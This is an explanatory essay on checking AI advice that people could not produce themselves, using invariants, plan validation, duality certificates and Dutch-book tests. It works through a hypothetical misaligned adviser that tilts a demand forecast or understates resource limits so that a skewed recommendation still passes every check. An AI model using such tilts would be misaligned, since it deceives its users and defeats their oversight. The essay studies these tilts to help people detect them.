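# Checking Long-Term Strategic and Research Advice That People Could Not Have Produced

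## What an invariant is and what makes one strong

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks where they cannot tell whether the output is right. In much of this work, people and capable models interact until they reach answers that the people can trust. A complementary approach is to look for errors. Someone who does not know the right answer may still know something about it. For example, the budget of any workable plan must add up, and the probabilities of rain and no rain tomorrow must sum to one. An *invariant* is a condition that every correct answer must satisfy and that people can test without knowing the answer. A *check* is the procedure for testing it.

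These checks are most useful for long-term advice. Suppose an AI system more capable than its users recommends a twenty-year plan, or reports a research conclusion that no human team could have reached. The users have no answer of their own to compare it with, and they have to decide before they can see the outcome. They can judge whether the advice convinces them, but its persuasiveness is no guide to its accuracy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems shifted people's views more than champion debaters did, and that people's sense of having heard lies had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of claims that were inaccurate.

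### The water plan

Throughout, we use an invented example that is small enough to work by hand. A city must choose how to secure its water for the next twenty years. It can either build a desalination plant or repair its leaking pipes and add a reservoir. A plan succeeds if the city gets through the twenty years without rationing and stays within its water budget. The city wants the plan that is more likely to succeed.

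Desalination does well if demand for water turns out to be high: it then succeeds with probability 0.8. If demand stays lower, the city pays for a plant that it hardly uses, and the probability drops to 0.3. Leak repair with a reservoir succeeds with probability 0.55 either way. Write *h* for the probability of high demand. The two plans then score:

- Desalination: 0.8*h* + 0.3(1 − *h*) = 0.3 + 0.5*h*
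- Leak repair with a reservoir: 0.55*h* + 0.55(1 − *h*) = 0.55

With the other figures fixed, the choice depends on *h*. If the adviser's honest estimate is 0.4, we can compare what happens when it reports 0.4 and when it reports 0.6.

| | Honest advice | Tilted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high demand | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Desalination succeeds | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 |
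| Leak repair with a reservoir succeeds | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Recommended plan | Leak repair with a reservoir | Desalination |

A *tilt* is a shift in one estimate, made to change the recommendation while everything else stays consistent with it. If 0.4 is the right figure, a city that follows the tilted advice has a 0.50 chance of success instead of 0.55. Among twenty such cities, one more would fail on average. Nobody could detect the loss from a single outcome, because the tilted plan still works half the time.

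### The definition

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the idea a formal statement. Take some questions x₁, …, xₙ whose true answers y₁, …, yₙ exist, though nobody knows them. An invariant consists of two relations, *P* on questions and *Q* on answers, both of which a person can verify, such that

*P*(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ *Q*(y₁, …, yₙ).

If *P* holds for the questions put to an adviser and *Q* fails for the adviser's answers, those answers cannot all be true, because the true ones would have satisfied *Q*. The person running the check doesn't need to know any yᵢ. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Winning requires surviving the group stage, so the forecaster must assign at least a 50% chance to Argentina surviving it, whether or not the first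 estimate is good. Software engineers call this method metamorphic testing. They run a program several times on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. Fluri and colleagues applied it to questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge, and found violations in a superhuman chess engine's position evaluations and in language models' forecasts and bail decisions.

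In the water plan, the city can put four questions to the adviser. How likely is high demand? How likely is desalination to succeed if demand is high, how likely if it is not, and how likely overall? These questions stand in a fixed relation (that is *P*), so the answers must obey the law of total probability (that is *Q*):

Pr(success) = Pr(success | high) × Pr(high) + Pr(success | not high) × (1 − Pr(high)).

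Suppose the adviser answers 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.60. The first three imply an overall figure of 0.50, not 0.60. This violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, but finding out which takes further investigation. The probability of high demand might be 0.6, the overall figure might be 0.50, or the figure for desalination at low demand might be about 0.47. The 0.8 cannot be the only error, because correcting it alone would require a probability of 1.05.

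Probabilities need a little more care than other answers, because it is not obvious what the "true answer" to a forecasting question is. High demand will either come or not, so in one sense the true answers are all 0 or 1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore require a condition to hold both for every way that events could turn out and for any correct forecast by someone who allows for chance. The law of total probability meets both requirements. A rule that every answer be 0 or 1 meets only the first, and would wrongly fault a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads.

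A single violation shows that the advice is inconsistent, but no number of passes can show that it is right. Fluri and colleagues warn, as software testers do, that finding no bugs does not mean there are none. How much evidence a pass provides depends on the check.

### Soundness and strength

A check is *sound* if it fails only advice that has a real fault. Its *strength* is the probability that it fails advice that is flawed in a stated way. A check that passes everything is sound but has no strength. Rejecting everything gives a check full strength but makes it useless, because it also rejects good advice.

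When an invariant is unsound, the problem is usually with *P*, because the questions are not related in the way the tester assumes. Suppose the city asks "Will demand be high in 2046?" and later, as a supposed rewording, "Will the city need more water in 2046 than it does today?" These are different events, so an adviser can reasonably give them different probabilities. For this reason, Fluri and colleagues checked their machine-written paraphrases by hand, though they acknowledged that they might have missed some unsound ones. They mainly used conditions that hold without exception, which catch fewer errors but leave less room for dispute. They expect that as models improve and errors become rarer, testers may have to accept looser conditions and have people or trustworthy models check each flagged error.

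The strength of a check can be measured. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave finance questions with known answers to two language models, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text, and scored how far the answers agreed, from 0 to 1. Of 23,170 observations, 2,014 had a wrong answer. If a score below 0.8 counts as a failed check, 801 of those failed, so the check's strength against ordinary mistakes was about 0.40.

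For 77.7% of the 1,213 wrong answers that passed, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. The error rates that Zhang and colleagues report imply that requiring perfect agreement would have raised the strength only to about 0.42. A model that is right on every version must give matching answers, but a model that consistently makes the same mistake passes just as easily.

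By their counts, the check failed in 2,378 cases, and the answer on record was correct in 1,577 of these, about two thirds. The check may still be sound, because if the alterations worked as intended, a disagreement means that the model got at least one version wrong. But a user who took each failure as proof that the answer in hand was false would have rejected about two correct answers for every wrong one. The sensible response to a failed check is to ask more questions. Discarding every answer that failed would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, which is a real gain, but an answer that passed could still be wrong.

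The 0.40 applies to exam-style questions and unintentional mistakes, so it would be a bad idea to use it for deliberate flaws.

### Gross errors and subtly misaligned advice

A *gross error* is a fault that a competent adviser with the user's aims would correct once someone pointed it out. The adviser who gave 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.60 made one, as does an adviser whose plan spends more than its budget. The user needs no theory of the adviser's motives here, because a well-meaning adviser will fix the error when shown the arithmetic.

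*Subtly misaligned advice* is competent and feasible, but it serves an aim other than the user's and harms the user in a small or hidden way. The tilted water plan is an example. Questioning the 0.6 won't expose the tilt, because the adviser can cite population growth, hotter summers and a factory that may open on the ring road, and an adviser who sincerely believed in 0.6 would give the same reply. The law of total probability doesn't help either, because both columns of the table satisfy it: 0.50 follows from 0.4, and 0.60 follows from 0.6. This check exposes the arithmetical slip but has zero strength against the tilt, so a check's strength can only be stated for a particular flaw.

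Detecting a tilt requires an *anchor*, a fact that people know independently of the adviser and can compare with its answers. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) used a good one, the prevailing wages in US labour records. They asked eleven language models to estimate the salaries of real jobs, half in AI and half in closely matched work outside it. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.03% on average and the others by 3.51%, and the tilt was in the same direction for all eleven. In a follow-up, changing only the job title from an ordinary one to its AI-related counterpart raised the predicted salary by about 10%, while the recorded wages for the same pairs of jobs differed by under 3%.

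Nothing about this bias points to a hidden aim, but it resembles a tilt. It shifts in one direction the kind of estimate that career advice rests on, and the shift is too small to look odd in any one case. Trabelsi and colleagues could detect it because they had 2,004 wage records. A single salary estimate that was ten per cent too high would look like ordinary error. The city has only one forecast and no record yet of the outcome to check it against.

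People bias their estimates too, often without meaning to. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public projects, treats over-optimism about costs, benefits and completion dates as a demonstrated and systematic tendency. Officials must correct for it at the outset, raising estimated costs and lowering estimated benefits by percentages that should reflect their organisation's past forecast errors. The correction, anchored in those errors, works on the average project and assumes that the bias will run the same way next time. That assumption is reasonable for optimism, but less so for an adviser with its own aim.

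### Putting advice into checkable form

Advice usually comes as prose that ends in a recommendation, such as that desalination is the more resilient choice given expected growth. The recommendation is a poor thing to test, because very different evaluations can lead to the same choice. In the water plan, an adviser who puts the probability of high demand at 0.51 and one who puts it at 0.99 both recommend desalination, although they disagree sharply about demand. If the first adviser's estimate drops to 0.49, the recommendation flips, even though the evaluation has barely changed. Comparing two recommendations therefore gives only weak evidence about whether the reasoning behind them agrees or contains a fault.

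Trabelsi and colleagues asked models for ranked lists of what to study, where to invest, which career to pursue and what company to start. An AI-related option appeared in about 75% of the lists, usually in first place. They declined to call this a bias because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear. They then turned to salaries, where a model's answer can be wrong.

So the user should ask for the claims the recommendation depends on. Quantities should come with units and, as HM Treasury suggests for costs and benefits, a central estimate and the lowest and highest reasonable values. Each stage of the plan needs a date, and every "likely" should become a probability of a definite event. Paleka and colleagues describe such events with a title that states the question, a body with detailed criteria for settling it, and a date by which it will be settled. For example,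 "Demand will probably be high" becomes a probability that average daily use will exceed a specific volume in a specific year, according to the water company's published meter readings.

Conditional forecasts, such as the 0.8 and the 0.3, also belong in the list. Events can test a conditional forecast only if its condition comes about. The city will see how desalination fares either with high demand or without it, so one of the two numbers will never be tested. That is a reason to check both in advance against the other things the adviser has said.

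The last item to extract is the variable on which the recommendation turns. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, study a near relative of it, the *crux*: a smaller question whose answer should shift belief about a larger one. A good crux is specific, possible to settle, and informative. For the question of whether the United States will enter a recession within two years, they count "Will investment in AI data centers plateau or contract in the next six months?" as a good candidate. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is too vague to settle. They measure how informative a crux is by how much uncertainty its answer removes on average:

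value of information = *H*(*p*) − [*q* *H*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*) *H*(*p*₀)].

Here *p* is the current probability of the larger event, *q* is the probability that the answer to the crux is "yes", and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the larger event after a "yes" and after a "no". *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for an even chance and zero for a certainty. On the honest figures, learning whether demand will be high removes about 0.18 bits of uncertainty about desalination (*p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.4, *p*₁ = 0.8, *p*₀ = 0.3). It removes none about leak repair, whose probability is 0.55 whether or not demand is high.

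The user should not leave the choice of this variable to the adviser. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose one crux for each of 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market price moved around the time each crux was settled. Even the best three models only narrowly beat a random-timing baseline. The cruxes had to settle within thirty days, so the test differs from finding what a twenty-year plan depends on, and models with greater general ability did score higher. Still, the result gives little reason to delegate the choice. An adviser whose aims differ from the user's would also have reason to direct attention away from the right variable.

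The user can often find the variable by arithmetic from the adviser's own numbers. Appraisers calculate a *switching value*, which is the value a key variable would have to take for an option to stop being worth choosing. They write the score as a function of the variable, set it to the point of indifference, and solve. HM Treasury advises officials to calculate switching values for at least the preferred option. In the worked case in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), an option costs £2,000,000 to set up and yields a net benefit of about £582,000. The set-up cost could rise by 29%, to about £2,582,000, before the net benefit fell to zero. The result is less sensitive to equipment costs. If they come in 40% above forecast every year, the net benefit is still £432,000, and on the same figures they would have to rise by roughly 155% to eliminate it.

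For the water plan, setting 0.3 + 0.5*h* equal to 0.55 gives *h* = 0.5, so the city should desalinate if *h* is higher and repair leaks if it is lower. The other numbers also have switching values. Under the tilted advice's estimates, desalination would lose its lead if its chance of success fell from 0.8 to about 0.72 under high demand or from 0.3 to 0.175 without it, or if leak repair's chance rose from 0.55 to 0.60. Demand is still the deciding variable, even though some of those margins are narrower than its own, because what matters is how far an estimate could move before anyone could show that it was wrong. Engineers can check the success rates of plants and pipe repairs against other cities' records. There is much less evidence to constrain a forecast of demand two decades from now, so one honest forecaster could defend 0.4 and another 0.6, on either side of the switching value.

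## Checking that resources, capacities and timings add up

Before the city argues about how likely high demand is, it should find out whether anyone could carry out the plan at all. A plan that needs more power, money or time than the city has will fail whatever demand turns out to be. The check is also cheap. The user starts by listing four kinds of item:

- *Stocks* are amounts held at a given date, such as the water in the reservoir or the money left in the budget.
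- *Flows* are amounts per unit of time, such as litres pumped per day.
- *Capacities* are upper limits on stocks and flows, such as the size of the reservoir or of the grid connection.
- *Precedence constraints* say which steps must finish before others can start.

The user then goes through the plan in date order. At each step, they add what came into each stock and subtract what went out. No stock may fall below zero, no stock or flow may exceed its capacity, and every step must come after the ones it depends on.

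A plan's totals can balance even when the order of its dates makes it impossible. Suppose the desalination plan closes an old wellfield at the start of year 4 and opens the new plant at the start of year 5. The wells supply 60,000 cubic metres a day and the plant will supply 100,000, so over twenty years the city gains much more water than it loses. But during year 4 it has to draw an extra 60,000 × 365 = 21.9 million cubic metres from its reservoir. If the reservoir holds 15 million and its other inflows and outflows cancel, it will be empty after 250 days. This is a gross error, and the adviser can fix it by keeping the wells open for another year.

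### Power for the desalination plant

Now suppose the plan allots the plant 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity. If each cubic metre of fresh water takes 3.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), the plant needs

100,000 × 3.5 = 350,000 kWh a day, and 350,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 14,600 kW, or 14.6 MW.

Ten megawatts would supply 240,000 kWh a day, enough for about 68,600 cubic metres, so the plan falls short by nearly a third. The 14.6 MW is also an average, so if the plant stood idle for maintenance one day in ten, it would need 16.2 MW on the other days to make the same amount of water.

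The verdict depends on the figure of 3.5 kWh per cubic metre, so the user should ask where it comes from. Most new plants use reverse osmosis, which forces seawater through a membrane. In *How much energy does desalinisation use?*, Ritchie estimates that this takes 2.5 to 3.5 kWh per cubic metre today and deliberately uses the top of that range. *Second-Pass Vessel Arrangement and Separation-Limited Operation in Two-Pass Seawater Reverse Osmosis* gives 3.5 to 5.0 for a commercial plant, including treatment before and after the membrane. The International Energy Agency's *Wired for water* gives about 2.5 to 6 for all the steps together, with the most modern plants below that range. The equipment maker Danfoss reports 1.86 for a project in the Canary Islands.

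| Energy per cubic metre | Average power for 100,000 cubic metres a day |
|---|---|
| 1 kWh (approximate theoretical minimum, from Ritchie) | 4.2 MW |
| 1.86 kWh (the best plant, from Danfoss) | 7.8 MW |
| 2.4 kWh (the switching value) | 10 MW |
| 2.5 to 6 kWh (typical range, from the IEA) | 10.4 to 25 MW |
| 3.5 kWh (the figure used here) | 14.6 MW |

An allotment of 4 MW would be too small for any reverse-osmosis plant that anyone could build. The allotment of 10 MW is too small for a typical plant but enough for the very best. The adviser could legitimately reply that it had a plant like the one in the Canary Islands in mind. Its plan would then also need a budget that covers equipment of that standard and a supplier willing to guarantee the figure, though by Danfoss's own account most plants still run well above 2.0.

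### Automatic plan validation

Software can do this work if the plan is in a formal language. Researchers in automated planning proposed the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) as a common standard in 1998. A PDDL description specifies what is true at the start, what must be true at the end, and which actions are available. Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the action can start, and *effects*, which are the changes it makes. For example, the preconditions for opening the desalination plant might be a finished building and a live grid connection. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action starts and the final state meets the goal.

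Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first built their validator, VAL, to check several thousand plans from a planning competition. VAL starts from the initial state and goes through the plan one action at a time, testing each action's preconditions and then applying its effects. It also handles quantities that change continuously. If a battery's charge must never fall below a minimum, testing it only at the start and end of an action may miss a dip in between, so VAL treats the charge as a function of time and looks for when it crosses the minimum. When a plan fails, VAL suggests repairs. Howey and colleagues note that some goals are too political or ambiguous for any planning language. People pursuing such goals can still formalise the essential parts of a plan and check whether those parts can run.

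A validator can be much simpler than the system whose plans it checks. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, argue that this simplicity is the main reason to trust a validator, because people can inspect a small program more easily. They considered the validator VAL too complicated to inspect with confidence, so they wrote another and used a theorem prover to show that its algorithm accepts exactly the plans that are valid under their definition. The two validators agreed on every test plan, and the new one never took more than a second. Abdulaziz and Koller also point out that VAL can reject valid plans if the user sets its required minimum time gap between actions too large.

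How often language models' plans pass formal checks depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) gave four older models 50 tasks in ordinary language, such as assigning patients to hospital beds, and checked the answers against PDDL descriptions that the models never saw. The best combination of model and prompt solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a whole plan in advance, but the best result was only 40% when the models acted one step at a time. Of the complete plans that failed, 89% included an action whose preconditions did not hold, a fault that step-by-step checks are designed to find.

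Newer models do much better. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, some requiring plans of more than a thousand steps, and checked every answer with VAL. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best conventional planning program solved 234. On PlanBench, an older set of mostly much smaller problems, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports an average success rate of about 97% for Gemini 3 Flash.

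As models improve, VAL will find fewer faults in their plans, but it will still reject every plan that violates a precondition, provided the task is described correctly.

The check also protects a user who has asked for something impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten tasks that no plan could solve. The models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts, and in most of the rest they tried to solve the task anyway. A city that asks for twenty years of secure water on half the necessary budget may likewise get a confidently written plan, but adding up the costs would show that they exceed the budget.

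### Madoff's missing options

A check of this kind also detected a fraud years before it collapsed. Bernard Madoff's investment fund in New York was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist whose firm had run a similar strategy, tried to reproduce Madoff's results and concluded that it was impossible. He took his calculations to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. His notes, which the SEC (2001) kept as an exhibit, show that he needed little information to reach this conclusion.

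Madoff claimed to use a "split-strike conversion". He would buy shares in 30 to 35 large companies that together tracked the S&P 100 index. He would also sell call options on the index, which brought in income but gave up some of the gains if the index rose, and buy put options, which pay out if the index falls far enough. A marketing sheet for a fund that invested with him said that the calls and the puts each matched the dollar value of the shares.

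Markopolos compared this with the number of contracts in existence. The Chicago Board Options Exchange had 102,745 call contracts on the index outstanding on 2 May 2000. Each covered 100 units of the index, which stood at 776.75, so together they covered about $8.0 billion of shares. The 122,731 put contracts covered about $9.5 billion.

He estimated that the strategy held $3 billion to $7 billion, or more. That would have required 38% to 88% of all the calls in existence, which was possible, so he needed some knowledge of the market to rule the strategy out. The fund's reported returns hardly moved with the index, and he argued that this would have taken far more options than the simple version of the strategy. He also knew that other traders would have noticed and exploited anyone who held even a third of the contracts. "This hedging cannot be taking place as described," he wrote. If the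 fund held $12 billion, the figure in his covering email, the basic strategy alone would have needed about one and a half times as many calls as existed.

He checked the returns in the same way, by looking for what could have produced the fund's reported gains of about 15.6% a year. Rises in the index couldn't have produced them, because the fund's correlation with the market was only 0.06. Dividends on the index yielded 0.94% a year, and there were too few options to explain the rest.

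The check worked because large investors wanted to know where their returns came from, so Madoff had to describe how he traded. Any account of trading implies contracts that other people also hold and record. Madoff's own brokerage produced his clients' statements, so he could make those show whatever he liked, but he had no control over the exchange's totals. Markopolos could therefore check Madoff's account against them. If Madoff had claimed only a secret method, Markopolos would have had no total to compare it with.

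Markopolos acknowledged that he had not proved the fund was a Ponzi scheme. The returns might have been real but earned in some other way, such as by trading ahead of the brokerage's customers. But the stated explanation was false, which was reason enough to investigate.

The SEC did not act on the warning, and corruption doesn't seem to be the reason. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that improper connections with the Madoff family had influenced the staff's work. Markopolos blamed a lack of expertise. According to *SEC incompetence and secrecy over Madoff enrages Congress*, he said the main calculations took about four hours but that the SEC had failed to recruit examiners who knew derivatives and quantitative finance. The Washington Times (2009) reported from his testimony that two investigators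 in the Boston office took him seriously, while senior officials and the New York office showed no interest.

SEC examiners eventually asked Madoff about the options. He told them that he no longer used any, and they dropped the subject, according to the law firm Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*. They should have treated his answer as a new plan and checked it from scratch. Without put options, nothing in the strategy explained how the fund had gained 0.30% in August 1998, when the market fell by 14.58%. Cooley adds that the SEC's enforcement staff never asked an independent party, such as the clearing house that keeps records of share holdings, whether the trades had taken place. One inquiry would have shown that Madoff had not made them.

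### Proving that a plan is the best one

The checks described so far test whether a plan is feasible. Subtly misaligned advice is feasible by definition, so it passes them. Ordinary plans can also be valid but wasteful. Corrêa and colleagues observed that when Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rearrange stacks of blocks, it often moved every block to the table and rebuilt the stacks from scratch, even where some of the existing stacks were usable. VAL accepts such a plan because it tests only the plan it is given and cannot determine whether a better one exists.

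For some problems, the adviser can prove that no better plan exists. Suppose the city has chosen leak repair and must divide a year's work between replacing water mains and fitting valves. Each unit of mains replacement saves 3 million litres a day, and each unit of valve fitting saves 2 million. With *x* units of the first and *y* of the second, neither below zero and fractions allowed, the city wants to maximise 3*x* + 2*y* within three limits:

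- *x* + *y* ≤ 4, because each unit occupies one crew and there are four crews
- *x* + 3*y* ≤ 6, because the units use one and three truckloads of parts and there are six truckloads
- *x* ≤ 3, because the city has three permits for digging up roads

The adviser recommends *x* = 2.8 and *y* = 1. This plan uses 3.8 crews, 5.8 truckloads and 2.8 permits, so it is feasible, and it saves 3 × 2.8 + 2 × 1 = 10.4 million litres a day. It stays slightly under each limit, which looks like ordinary caution.

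To check whether the city could do better, we can assign each resource a value in millions of litres a day: 2 for a crew, 0 for a truckload of parts and 1 for a permit. A unit of mains replacement uses one of each, worth 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is exactly what it saves. A unit of valve fitting uses a crew and three truckloads, worth 2 + 3 × 0 = 2, which is also what it saves. No plan can therefore save more than the value of the resources it uses. The whole supply is worth 2 × 4 + 0 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 11, so no plan can save more than 11. The plan *x* = 3, *y* = 1 stays within all three limits and saves 11, so it is the best possible. The adviser's plan saves 0.6 million litres a day less, a shortfall of about 5%.

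This argument works for any *linear program*, which is a problem where the objective and the limits are all sums of fixed multiples of the variables. Write the problem as maximising *c*·*z* subject to *Az* ≤ *b* and *z* ≥ 0. Here *z* lists the amounts of each activity, *c* what a unit of each is worth, *A* the resources each uses, and *b* the supply of each resource. Choose prices *p* ≥ 0 high enough that the resources for each activity cost at least what the activity is worth, which in symbols is *A*ᵀ*p* ≥ *c*. Then every feasible plan satisfies

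*c*·*z* ≤ (*A*ᵀ*p*)·*z* = *p*·(*Az*) ≤ *p*·*b*.

The first inequality holds because no activity is worth more than its resources cost, and the last because the plan uses no more of any resource than there is. Mathematicians call this result *weak duality* and the prices *dual prices*. *Strong duality* is the further theorem that some set of prices makes the two ends equal whenever a linear program has a best plan.

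The prices are an example of a *certificate*, extra information supplied with an answer that lets a weaker party verify that answer. Finding the best plan for thousands of activities may require a powerful computer, but checking the prices takes only multiplication and addition. Strong duality guarantees that an adviser that has found the best plan can supply matching prices, so the user can reasonably demand them.

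An adviser that wants the city to accept 10.4 cannot forge this certificate. Prices that added up to 10.4 would prove that no plan saves more, but the plan above saves 11, so no such prices exist. The adviser can only offer prices that prove a weaker bound. For example, a price of 3 for each crew and 0 for everything else gives a valid upper bound of 12. The user then knows that the recommended plan falls short of the best by at most 1.6, and can ask for better prices or run a standard solver. If the user insists on a gap of zero, the check rejects every plan that is even slightly worse than the best.

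Few twenty-year plans can be written down so completely. Some include choices that come only in whole numbers, and then even the best plan can fall short of the bound that the prices give. If each plant needs two units of land and the city has three, it can build only one plant, but the bound is 1.5. Many objectives are also hard to express as a formula. A city may care about fairness between districts or about keeping its options open, and a certificate doesn't show how well a plan meets an aim left out of *c*.

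### When the adviser supplies the model

A certificate proves that a plan is best for the problem as stated. If the adviser also states the problem, it can choose one for which its preferred plan is best. Suppose it tells the city that sickness leaves only 3.8 crews available and that part of one permit will lapse, leaving 2.8. The plan that saves 10.4 is then the best, and the same prices as before prove it, since 2 × 3.8 + 0 × 6 + 1 × 2.8 = 10.4. The adviser changed the answer by understating one limit by 5% and another by about 7%, and every calculation that follows is correct.

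Formal plans have the same weakness. An adviser that writes both the plan and its PDDL description can leave out an inconvenient precondition, such as the live grid connection, and VAL will pass the plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the formal description themselves and hiding it from the models. Users can do something similar by writing down the limits before they see the plan. They should also get each number from whoever keeps the record, such as the number of crews from the city's payroll and the deliverable power from the grid operator.

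Cost estimates are harder to check, because there is no record yet of what the project will cost. An adviser that chooses every entry in a budget can always make it add up. The Treasury's corrections for past over-optimism help with ordinary bias, and bids from suppliers help more, because a supplier who bids too low loses money. If an estimate is still uncertain, the user can repeat the check with an unfavourable value, as Ritchie did with energy use. If the plan then fails the check, its feasibility depends on that estimate, and the user knows to investigate it.

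None of these checks can test the demand forecast in the water plan. Let *d* and *r* be the shares of the decision given to desalination and to leak repair, with *d* + *r* ≤ 1. On the tilted forecast, the city maximises 0.60*d* + 0.55*r*, and a dual value of 0.60 on the constraint *d* + *r* ≤ 1 proves that desalination is best. On the honest forecast, it maximises 0.50*d* + 0.55*r*, and a dual value of 0.55 proves that leak repair is best. Both certificates are valid, and the city has no payroll or meter reading it could use to choose between the forecasts.

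## Checking probabilities for guaranteed losses

The city now has two forecasts of high demand, 0.4 and 0.6, each with a valid certificate. It can't look up the right probability, but it can check whether the adviser's probabilities are consistent with each other. The law of total probability showed that one adviser's answers of 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.60 were inconsistent. That law is only one of many rules that probabilities must obey, and betting can be used to test all of them at once.

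Treat each stated probability as a price. An adviser who puts the probability of high demand at 0.4 must be willing to buy or sell, for £0.40, a ticket that pays £1 if demand is high. A conditional probability becomes the price of a ticket that counts only if its condition comes about. If it doesn't, the seller refunds the buyer. Now suppose a trader makes four deals with the adviser who gave those answers:

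- sell a ticket on desalination succeeding, for £0.60
- buy a ticket on it succeeding if demand is high, for £0.80
- buy a ticket on it succeeding if demand is not high, for £0.30
- buy half a ticket on high demand, for £0.20

| What happens | Ticket sold | "If high" ticket | "If not high" ticket | Half ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand, plant succeeds | −£0.40 | +£0.20 | refunded | +£0.30 | +£0.10 |
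| High demand, plant fails | +£0.60 | −£0.80 | refunded | +£0.30 | +£0.10 |
| Lower demand, plant succeeds | −£0.40 | refunded | +£0.70 | −£0.20 | +£0.10 |
| Lower demand, plant fails | +£0.60 | refunded | −£0.30 | −£0.20 | +£0.10 |

The trader makes £0.10 whatever happens. That is the gap between the adviser's 0.60 and the 0.50 that its other three answers imply.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets at the stated probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens. Probabilities are *coherent* if a single probability distribution fits them all. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that, for any finite collection of events, the stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. If a single distribution fits all the prices, every bet at those prices breaks even on average under that distribution. Any combination of the bets does too, so it can't make money in every case.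 Conversely, any incoherence, even one that shows up only across many answers, lets a trader make a certain profit. A search for the best bets therefore covers every rule of probability that applies to the events.

### Finding the best bets

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this search on forecasts from language models. They start with events *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ and the model's probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ. They then list every way in which the events could turn out together. These combined outcomes are the *atoms*, such as the four rows of the table above. Write *M*ᵢⱼ = 1 if event *i* happens in atom *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. Let *b*ᵢ be the stake on event *i*, with a negative stake for a bet against it. Doubling every stake would double the profit, so the stakes may add up to at most 1. The largest profit that the trader can guarantee is then

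max over *b* with Σᵢ|*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1 of [ min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ) ].

The inner part is what the bets earn in the worst atom, and the outer part maximizes that amount over the choice of bets.

This is a linear program, like the problem of dividing crews between water mains and valves. By duality, the largest guaranteed profit equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set, where distance is the largest change to any single probability. The user also gets an easily verified certificate, which is a list of bets if the probabilities are incoherent, or a distribution that reproduces them if they are coherent.

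In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between one standard deviation below zero and zero, 0.3833 that it would be between zero and one standard deviation above, and 0.8167 that it would be in either range. The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. The best trade buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range. If the return lands in either range, the ticket bought on that range pays exactly what the trader owes on the ticket sold; otherwise nobody pays anything. The trader keeps the difference in price, 0.0334 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.011 per unit staked. Raising each of the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 would make them coherent, as the dual reading requires.

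The number of atoms can double with each new yes-or-no event, so twenty events can produce more than a million. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, recalls the known result that testing full coherence is NP-complete, so nobody has a method that stays fast as the number of events grows. A user should therefore test small groups of closely related questions. Adding questions cannot reduce the largest guaranteed profit, so any incoherence found in a small group remains in the full set, although small groups may miss some incoherences.

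### Fifteen models on the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 stock-days, each consisting of one stock on one date. For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's last sixty daily returns, without its name, and asked it to forecast which of four ranges the next day's return would fall in. The four ranges can be combined into fourteen events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked about each one in a separate session, so the model had no access to its other answers.

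The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. By the dual reading, making Mistral's fourteen answers consistent would typically require changing at least one by about twenty percentage points. Rounding doesn't explain even the smaller figure, because the models answered to four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

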